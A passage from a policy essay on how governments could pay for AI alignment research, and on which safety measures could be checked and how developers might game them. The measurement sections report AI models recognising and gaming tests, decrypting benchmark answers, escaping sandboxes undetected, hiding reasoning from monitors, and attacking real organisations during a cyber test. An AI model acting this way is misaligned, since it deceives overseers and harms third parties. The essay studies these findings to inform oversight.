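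ARI's main example of the problem is OpenAI, which in 2023 promised 20% of its computing power to a new team working on the alignment of very capable AI, then disbanded the team within a year. According to *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026), the team received only 1 to 2%.

The credit's value is unclear. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's explanation of the proposal, gives the example of a developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research and earns $10 million, but describes the $10 million as income exempt from tax. At the 21% federal rate, that exemption would save the developer $2.1 million, about 5% of the research cost, whereas a $10 million credit would cover 25%. A developer that makes a loss owes no income tax, so Haykel suggests that the government could pay the credit in cash or let the developer sell it.

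The larger problem is deciding what counts as safety research. ARI lists eight areas, which include alignment but also data privacy, "human-AI collaboration" and "robustness and fail-safe mechanisms". Suppose a developer spent $40 million on safety research last year. This year it could keep that spending the same, increase it by half, or keep it the same and relabel $60 million of ordinary engineering as safety research. For example, it could call work to stop its coding assistant from crashing "robustness", and a redesigned interface "human-AI collaboration". The table shows a full 25% credit for each case, calculated either on everything the developer claims or only on the increase since last year.

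| This year | Safety research done | Safety research claimed | Credit on the whole claim | Credit on the increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $40 million | $40 million | $0 | $0 |
| Real increase | $60 million | $60 million | $15 million | $5 million |
| Relabelling | $40 million | $100 million | $25 million | $15 million |

The developer that only relabels projects in its accounts earns more than the one that does more research. It doesn't have to lie, because each relabelled project fits one of the eight areas. Publication would help outsiders spot relabelling, but the proposal lets developers withhold sensitive details.

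Both ways of calculating the credit have other flaws. If the credit applies to the whole claim, as Haykel's example implies, a developer that raises its spending from $40 million to $41 million gets $10.25 million for $1 million of extra research. If it applies only to the increase, extra spending this year makes next year's credit harder to earn, as with the English vaccination payments.

Better definitions would only partly solve the problem because, as Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. Tax officials already struggle to establish who owns a computer, which is much easier than establishing whether an experiment was about safety. The existing US research credit covers payments for the use of someone else's computers, and the Treasury has rules to stop companies from renting their own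 computers back to themselves. OpenAI wants those rules updated, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense*, an opinion piece, argues that reserving capacity in another company's data centre is not the same as owning it.

Arbel calls relabelling the most serious objection to such subsidies, but replies that developers already have enough incentive to improve their models' abilities. Using elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy to that work would therefore be irrational, especially given the risk to their reputation. This answers the worry that the credit would speed up the development of more powerful AI, but not the worry that the government would pay for work developers were going to do anyway, since they could claim the credit for that work just by changing their accounts.

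A credit may also be too small to change how developers use scarce chips. Gan cites Anthropic's statement that demand for its computing power has historically exceeded supply, so computing used for safety research must be taken from customers or other research. If a developer could earn $30 million from customers with computing that costs $10 million, a 25% credit on that cost would make up only $2.5 million of the lost revenue.

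### Using the rest of the tax code

In *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 law review article, Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose combining a research credit with tax breaks for buyers of safe AI products. They would also take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety projects. They argue that the tax code can make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable, which matters to politicians who fear that regulation would help China.

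Eyal-Cohen and Arbel model their research credit on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave companies a tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. Regulators have since approved hundreds of such drugs. Arbel points out that drug companies already had plenty of money, and the credit changed where they spent it. But the Act also gave successful companies seven years of exclusive sales, so the approvals cannot be attributed to the tax credit alone. A drug company also has to show a regulator that its drug works before selling it, and alignment research has no equivalent test. Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft of the article, reports that Eyal-Cohen and Arbel accept this difference. They would start with broad categories of spending and refine them later, because waiting for perfect measures would favour work on capability.

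The tax break for buyers would reward adoption of safety methods. Arbel imagines a business choosing between two AI services, only one of which comes with a 10% tax credit for passing a safety certification. As with credits for energy-efficient appliances, foreign companies would also have a reason to meet the American standard. Because the certifier decides who benefits, developers would have a strong incentive to build models to pass its tests, as eClinicalWorks allegedly did with its medical records software.

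Taking back tax benefits requires someone to decide that a failure was serious and that the developer could have prevented it. Narotzki warns that tax authorities may lack the expertise, that companies could exploit loopholes and that some might move abroad. In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) raise similar concerns about AI taxes in general and argue that each tax must match a specific harm.

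The effect of a subsidy also depends on which developer receives it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen et al., 2023) models developers racing to build a dangerous technology. In the model, subsidising a developer that is much more careful than its rivals often improves safety, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more careful can often do harm. One possible reason is that the subsidy makes the race closer, which gives every developer more reason to cut corners.

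### Rewards for measured safety

A research tax credit pays for effort even if the research finds nothing. Rehse et al. (2024) propose in *Safe AI Made in the EU* that the EU pay for results instead. It would set a series of milestones, such as a level of factual accuracy, and pay a fixed reward to the first developer whose model reached each one. Companies and universities could compete using any technique, and a board of experts would advise on the measures and the rewards.

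A poor measure would be easy to game. If the EU counted how often a model used certain forbidden words, developers could train it to avoid those words and still produce harmful content using others. Rehse et al. therefore want several teams to try to make each model misbehave, using different approaches so that developers cannot prepare for one known test. A model that refused every request would be safe but useless, so the milestones would also need to include usefulness. Rehse et al. suggest measuring that with blind comparisons, in which members of the public choose between answers from two unnamed models. They consider these comparisons hard to game, although a developer could still win votes with answers that please people more than they help them.

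The EU would also have to decide how much to pay, and developers have a reason to exaggerate their costs. Rehse et al. would ask a random sample of developers to name the smallest reward they would compete for and the most they would pay for the chips used to train AI. Each would then buy chips at the price named by a developer that had asked for a similar reward. Suppose a developer needs €20 million and values a chip at €25,000, but claims to need €50 million. It would be matched with a developer that has bigger plans and values a chip at €35,000, so the exaggerating developer would overpay by €10,000 per chip. This would only weakly deter exaggeration unless the developer had to buy a lot of chips, and Rehse et al. accept that developers could collude to push rewards up.

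The University of Maryland's *Harnessing Market Forces* describes an auction that would reward companies for exceeding a minimum standard. Each company submits a model to a regulator with a bid representing what it has spent to make the model comply. The regulator rejects models below the minimum, pairs the others at random and rewards the company with the safer model in each pair. Companies that lose do not get their spending back.

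Suppose the reward is worth $8 million, and spending another $2 million on safety raises a company's chance of winning it from 30% to 60%. The extra spending adds $2.4 million to the company's expected reward, so the company has a reason to go beyond the minimum. With a fixed standard and no auction, it would spend only enough to pass. In the researchers' model, the auction increased participation by 15% and spending on compliance by 20%.

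Those figures are theoretical, and nobody has run the auction. The regulator does not exist yet, and there is no agreed way to score a model's safety. If the scores measure safety poorly, companies will compete by spending money on whatever raises them. As with hospitals in the Premier scheme, a company can improve and still lose. Random pairing would work less well among frontier developers, because there are so few that each could guess its likely opponents.

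### Prizes

Prizes are an old way of paying for results. In 2004 the US military research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a self-driving car that could complete a 142-mile desert course. The judges only had to check whether a car reached the finish. Every entrant failed, so DARPA paid nothing. It doubled the prize, and the next year five vehicles completed a similar course.

In *AI safety prizes*, Delaney argues that prizes work well when nobody can predict the winner, judges can easily verify a solution and the funder wants publicity. In much alignment research, judges cannot easily verify a solution. Delaney doubts that anyone can specify what a solution to the alignment problem, or even to part of it, should look like in enough detail for a technical prize. If the prize criteria are wrong, competitors will meet them without solving the problem.

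A panel of experts could judge instead. Delaney considers a prize of perhaps billions of dollars that a varied group of safety researchers would award only if they agreed with high certainty that alignment was solved. But progress will probably come in many small steps, which a single prize at the end would not reward. Smaller prizes for the best papers would take up the experts' time, and researchers might write what they expected the judges to like.

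Some narrower problems are easier to specify:

- A developer could build a monitoring system around a weak AI model that has to catch harmful actions by a stronger, deliberately misaligned one, with a minimum success rate and a limit on computing power.
- Researchers could look for a hidden trigger that someone has planted in a model. The trading firm Jane Street and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel ran a $50,000 competition of this kind.
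- Engineers could build devices that restrict a data centre to running existing models, so that nobody can use it to train new ones. Delaney thinks hardware for verifying how companies use their computing power is the most promising subject for prizes.

Even when a prize is well specified, competitors have a reason to hide early results and failed attempts, so teams repeat each other's work. Small groups may also be unable to pay for years of research in the hope of winning. Delaney suggests combining prizes with grants and giving smaller prizes for partial results on condition that the winners share those results.

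Arbel would also offer prestige, including a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year and a public leaderboard. The precedent is the Malcolm Baldrige National Quality Award, which carries no cash. An analysis put the award's benefits at about 820 times its costs, but that figure deserves caution because the government's standards agency both commissioned the analysis and runs the award. Arbel says prestige cannot easily be gamed, but a leaderboard would be unreliable if the tests behind it were.

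### Promising to buy before the product exists

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that meets a set standard. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to vaccines against pneumococcal disease, which causes pneumonia and meningitis. If a manufacturer supplied low-income countries with a vaccine that met the standard, the donors would top up the price of the first doses. By 2020 three vaccines had qualified, and more than 150 million children had received one of them. The vaccines saved an estimated 700,000 lives.

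The donors paid only for vaccines that worked and that countries used, so manufacturers had a reason to both develop and supply them. But a pneumococcal vaccine for children had been on sale in the United States since 2000, so the commitment was mainly needed to get versions that suited poorer countries, and enough doses of them. Without a comparison, we also can't tell how many of the vaccinated children would have received a vaccine later anyway.

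A government could make a similar promise to top up the price of the first monitoring systems that meet a standard for catching harmful actions by AI agents. This would work best for a product that engineers already know roughly how to build. Nobody could yet write the standard for a method that might control a much more capable future model.

### Government as a buyer

Governments can also favour safer suppliers when they buy AI. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" under which developers that lead on safety would get priority for federal contracts, faster security clearance and access to government data. Officials would have to judge which developers qualify, and they would have an incentive to accept whichever certificate was easiest to check.

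Government purchasing power can also penalise a developer for restricting how its models are used. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Its terms prohibited the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded in February 2026 that the company accept "all lawful uses" within three days. Anthropic refused, and on 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon then ordered its removal within 180 days.

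*Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the designation as the first of its kind for an American company. The designation also affects defence contractors, which may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two separate laws. In August Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that the ruling leaves the Pentagon free to choose another supplier but bars it from punishing the company through measures outside the contract.

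On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a national-security risk under a 2018 law on government purchasing. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse wrote on 20 November that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of early December the ruling still stands, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the 2018 law.

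The Pentagon objected to limits on what a customer may do with a model, not to a method for making the model safe. A military also has good reason not to depend on a supplier that can forbid lawful operations. But developers often enforce their limits by training models to refuse certain requests, so a buyer who objects to the limits may also object to the training. A developer that hopes for government contracts must now weigh that risk against any advantage it might gain from a safety charter.

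### Research grants and payments for use

Research tax credits, prizes and grants pay people to find methods, but developers might not use what they find. A company that publishes a safety technique bears the cost of developing it, and its rivals can copy it for free or ignore it. Tax breaks for buyers, advance purchases and government contracts pay for use. HITECH also paid for use, but hospitals could already buy electronic record systems when it began.

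To pay for the use of alignment methods, someone has to determine which methods work. Arbel accepts that AI does not yet have a proven safety measure equivalent to the car seat belt, and sees research incentives partly as a way to find one. Once a method is well established, courts could treat failure to use it as negligence, which would give developers a reason to adopt it without further payment.

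Grants are the simplest way to fund research before anyone can specify the result. The UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. It offers outside researchers grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. A panel judges proposals before the work begins, so small groups can take part without risking their own money. The panel may fund a well-written plan that leads nowhere, but applicants can't win a grant by inflating a test score.

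Grant-makers still have to choose what to fund. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI safety and security from 1 to 5, both for importance and for how much progress $10 million would bring over two years. Monitoring AI agents scored 4.67 for importance and 4.22 for progress, and six of the ten highest-ranked areas concerned better tests for dangerous abilities.

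Only 53 of the 515 people invited took part, and some of the top scores come from three or four people. Respondents chose which areas to rate, and the researchers had mainly recruited people who had written leading papers in each area, so many were probably rating their own field. The answers also date from early 2025 or before, when AI agents were much less capable.

Eight areas scored high on importance but low on what $10 million could achieve. They include protecting model weights from theft and working out how models reason internally. O'Brien and colleagues think the eight areas need larger, multi-year programmes. Grants suit such programmes better than prizes do, because few research groups outside the big companies could pay for that much work in advance.

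## What could be measured and paid for in alignment

Unlike research grants, most incentives depend on something the payer can check, such as the recorded blood pressure used in the QOF. For an AI developer, this could be an action, such as running a test before releasing a model. It could also be the model's score on the test, or what happens when people use the model. These correspond roughly to medicine's process indicators, intermediate outcomes and outcomes.

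| What the incentive follows | Example from 2026 | How well it predicts safety | Who can check it | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running a stated test before release | Outside tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 | Poorly, unless the developer acts on the result | Anyone, if the tester can publish | Pick an easy test or an early version |
| Keeping a model's reasoning readable | UK government tests of several companies' models | Fairly well, while the reasoning matches the actions | Testers with access to the model | Train the model to write harmless-looking reasoning |
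| Publishing results | Anthropic's August risk report | Poorly | Anyone | Leave out awkward results |
| Score on a test | Rates of rule-breaking in simulations | Uncertain, because models often recognise tests | Testers with access to the model | Try many versions until one passes |
| Incidents | Break-ins by AI agents during testing | Best, but incidents are rare | Mostly the developer | Search less thoroughly |

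### Acts

A payer can easily check whether a developer had its model tested. METR (2026), the organisation that investigated the OpenAI incident, assessed how well Mythos 5.2 could do AI research before Anthropic released it in November. METR worked without payment, and Anthropic could review and edit its summary. METR's observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, so a payer would need to confirm that the developer had tested the version it later sold. Even a well-run test makes a model safer only if the developer acts on the result, just as a blood pressure check helps only if someone treats the patient.

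Developers can also control whether the public sees the result. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause serious harm by acting against its wishes. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a developer with a large payment at stake would have more reason to use a veto, so a payer should count only tests that the tester is free to publish.

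It is harder to check whether a model's reasoning has been kept readable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a second AI system can read it and block harmful actions. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) studies how well this works. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In May, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and assessed how monitoring might get worse (*Loss of Oversight*). By December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) found that many of the properties that make models monitorable were weakening, some faster than UK AISI had expected.

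凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on these findings, reports that without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

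An outside tester could repeat these measurements on each new model, and a payer could reward developers whose models stay readable. Training a model against a monitor can make the monitor less reliable, because the model may learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it. The payer would therefore need to see training records as well as scores.

Anyone can check whether a developer published its results, and disclosure laws in California and elsewhere already require some publication, but the developer still chooses what to include. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. In November, Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure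 the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. Without that estimate, readers cannot tell how far to discount the other scores.

### What a test score measures

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions or tasks. In 2024 Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rose with models' general capability. For example, a quiz about common misconceptions is easier for a model that knows more. A bonus for such a score would pay developers to make their models more capable, which they already want to do. Arbel argues that this overlap between safety and capability makes it harder to write clear safety standards.

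In newer tests of behaviour, a tester gives an AI agent a task in a simulated workplace and records whether it breaks the rules. Scores on these tests do not necessarily improve as models become more capable. In one experiment, UK AISI told models to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

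That 45% leaves out the 64% of episodes in which the model refused to try. Counting those, the rate is about 16% (0.36 × 0.45). The 45% rate is more useful for judging what a model could do if it stopped refusing, and the 16% rate for judging what this version did. A payer that did not specify which rate it wanted would get the lower one. UK AISI also tested the model without its usual safeguards, so neither rate is what customers would see.

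Models can also find the answers to a test. BrowseComp measures how well a model tracks down obscure information on the web, but its answers have leaked into papers, blog posts and shared code. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases where the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. Nobody had to cheat on purpose, whereas eClinicalWorks allegedly typed the test's codes into its software. Payers would need questions that neither the developer nor the model had seen.

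### Models that recognise a test

UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes what the institute found when it tested models before release. In 96% of episodes in one such test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone in a few months from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of American models.

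A model can raise the possibility that it is in a test without behaving any differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested this with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. The added line stated that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With it, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed (57% to 53%). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, with stronger safeguards against misuse. peralice's experiment took a couple of days and used a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

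Awareness of being tested does not always make a model look better. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests at OpenAI and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Correctly telling it what the test measured raised its score substantially, while giving it a wrong description lowered its score substantially. For instance, an agent that thinks a test measures persistence might push past a warning it would obey in real work.

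The two experiments may be connected, since the line that reduced Fable 5.2's cheating also hinted at what the test was for. If so, a safety score partly measures how well the model guesses the tester's purpose. British doctors had to adjust a reading to make it look better, but a developer could earn a bonus without doing anything dishonest, because its model behaves better when it guesses that purpose correctly.

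### Lucky passes and tiny differences

Suppose a test catches an unsafe model 95% of the time. A developer trains 20 versions, all unsafe, and submits them one at a time until one passes. The chance that all 20 fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one passes is about 64%, compared with 5% for a single attempt.

The calculation assumes that the versions' results are independent. Versions of the same model tend to fail in the same ways, which lowers the chance that at least one passes by luck. But if the developer uses each failure to adjust the next version to the test, the chance could be higher than 64%. A payer could require developers to declare every attempt, or make any version that passes take a second test with new questions. If passing is pure luck, the chance that any of the 20 versions passes both tests is about 5%. A second test helps much less if the unsafe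 version passed because it recognised the first, since it may also recognise the second.

Payers might also want to reward the developer with the better score. *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to leave its sandbox in controlled tests. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for the older Mythos 5.

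In a test with 1,000 scenarios per model, rates of 3.1% and 3.3% would mean 31 failures against 33, which could easily be luck. The number of scenarios needed to tell two failure rates apart is roughly

n = 7.84 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

for each model, where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 7.84 comes from the usual standards of a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For 3.1% and 3.3%, the answer is 7.84 × 0.06195 / 0.000004, or about 121,000 scenarios per model. They would also have to be genuinely different scenarios, because running the same one many times mostly shows how the model handles that scenario. About 20 scenarios would be enough to tell 3.1% from 39%.

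A bonus for the best score would therefore often go to the luckiest of several similar developers, whereas a minimum standard could still identify a model as bad as Mythos 5. Even if a model passes 1,000 scenarios without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.3%, which would mean 3,000 failures in a million similar tasks. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that average scores are the wrong evidence for safety, because the aim is to show that severe failures won't happen.

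### Incidents

Incidents are the closest equivalent to patients' deaths or strokes, since they involve real harm or a real breach. In one UK AISI test, Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network but also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. In one case it attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that others rely on.

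*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. The model often reasoned, without good grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that it is in a simulation. This is a good reason to keep using simulations, since a model that misbehaves because it thinks nothing is real can make the same mistake in a real situation.

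The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how hard it looks. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had broken into other organisations' systems. The scan had missed some transcripts, including one that showed a fourth incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a later search of about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan picked out 9.2 million for a Claude model to review, and the search found no other incidents as serious. A fine for each incident would have given Anthropic a reason to stop after the first scan, and a developer that never looked would have had nothing to report.

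The number of incidents may also fall for reasons that have little to do with the model. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, which had connected the models to the internet by mistake. UK AISI had connected its test to the internet deliberately, but no longer does so by default. Correcting the partner's mistake and changing UK AISI's default could both reduce incidents next year even if the models were no safer, much as hospital readmission rates fell partly because hospitals changed how they classified patients.

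A payer could reward developers for looking for problems instead of for reporting few of them, for example by paying them to let an outside body check a random sample of transcripts. This would still not measure the risk of catastrophe, because neither careful nor careless developers have had one so far.

### What alignment methods cost

A "safety tax" is the loss, usually in performance, that comes from making a system safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that the higher this tax is, the stronger the incentive to skip the safety work. Its extreme example is limiting AI to its 2010 capabilities, which would be safe but would sacrifice so much ability that nobody would agree to it.

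Some methods have a low tax or even pay for themselves. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Dung and Mai explain that it makes a raw model much easier to use, costs a moderate amount and fits with other training. Developers now use it by default because it improved the product, so a subsidy today would mostly pay for what they already do. Having one AI system monitor another is also now common, according to Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

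Alignment pretraining is a newer method with a measured cost. Language models first learn from large amounts of text, including many stories and articles about dangerous AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained small models (6.9 billion parameters) on 550 billion tokens, or pieces of words. For one version, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems that behaved well in difficult situations. They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown.

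| Share of misaligned choices | Ordinary training data | With documents about well-behaved AI |
|---|---|---|
| Questions used to write the documents | 45% | 9% |
| Questions kept out of the documents | 40% | 6% |
| First set of questions, after further training and a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest | 34% | 9% |

Adding the documents lowered average performance on seven tests of general ability only slightly, by at most 4 percentage points. Each training run took about 20,000 hours on an H100 AI chip, so 1% more data would add only about 200 hours, besides the cost of writing the documents. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of training, so a developer could add them to an existing model without retraining it from scratch.

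But a developer competing for customers might not accept a loss of 4 points, and the study doesn't show whether the loss would be larger or smaller in a frontier model. The test is also a limited guide to behaviour, because a model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, close to the original 45%. And the study shows how easily a developer could train for a score. The researchers generated an average of 2,815 documents about good behaviour for each question in the first set. They kept the second set separate to check that the improvement carried over to new questions, but a developer paid for its score on a published test would have no reason to do that.

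### Paying before a method is proven

The obvious objection to these incentives is that they are premature, because no alignment method has a record like that of the treatments in the medical schemes. Dung and Mai argue that no single technique guarantees enough safety, and the usual answer is to combine several. If ten methods each fail 10% of the time, the chance that all ten fail together is one in ten billion if the failures are independent, but 10% if the methods all fail in the same circumstances. After comparing seven methods, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that many weaknesses are shared. A scheme that paid for each method adopted could therefore pay for ten methods and get no more safety than from one.

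Arbel replies that incentives can help to find methods that work, which is a good argument for some incentives but not others. A tax break for buying certified AI is useful only if the certification is reliable. A payment to test a method, or to have another team repeat the test, is useful even if the method fails, because the payer still learns something from the result.

Independent replication is rare in alignment research. Navaie checked ten alignment papers and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its main claim, though nine discussed their limitations. This was a pilot, and Navaie coded all the papers alone. Even so, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing such checks is about 28%. Academic careers reward new results, so researchers have little reason to repeat others' work without extra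 money.

Repeating the four main training runs in the alignment pretraining study would take about 80,000 chip-hours, or $200,000 at an assumed price of $2.50 per chip-hour. That is well below the £1 million limit on grants from the UK's Alignment Project. Tice and colleagues have shared their models, data and tests, so another team could check part of the result for much less by writing new questions for the existing models.

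Paying only for confirmations, or only for failed replications, would give replicators a reason to favor that result. A fixed fee, agreed before the work starts and paid whatever the result, avoids this. As with auditors, the payer, not the developer, should choose the team. Navaie proposes a scoring system that funders could use to judge whether others can check a safety claim, with different levels of disclosure for dangerous or commercially sensitive details. Two scorers who applied it to eight papers agreed fairly well (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement).

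Outside teams can repeat experiments on small models, but they cannot retrain a frontier model, and a method that works at 6.9 billion parameters may fail in a much more capable system. To find out, a payer would have to fund the developer to run the larger experiment, on the condition that it gives independent researchers access.
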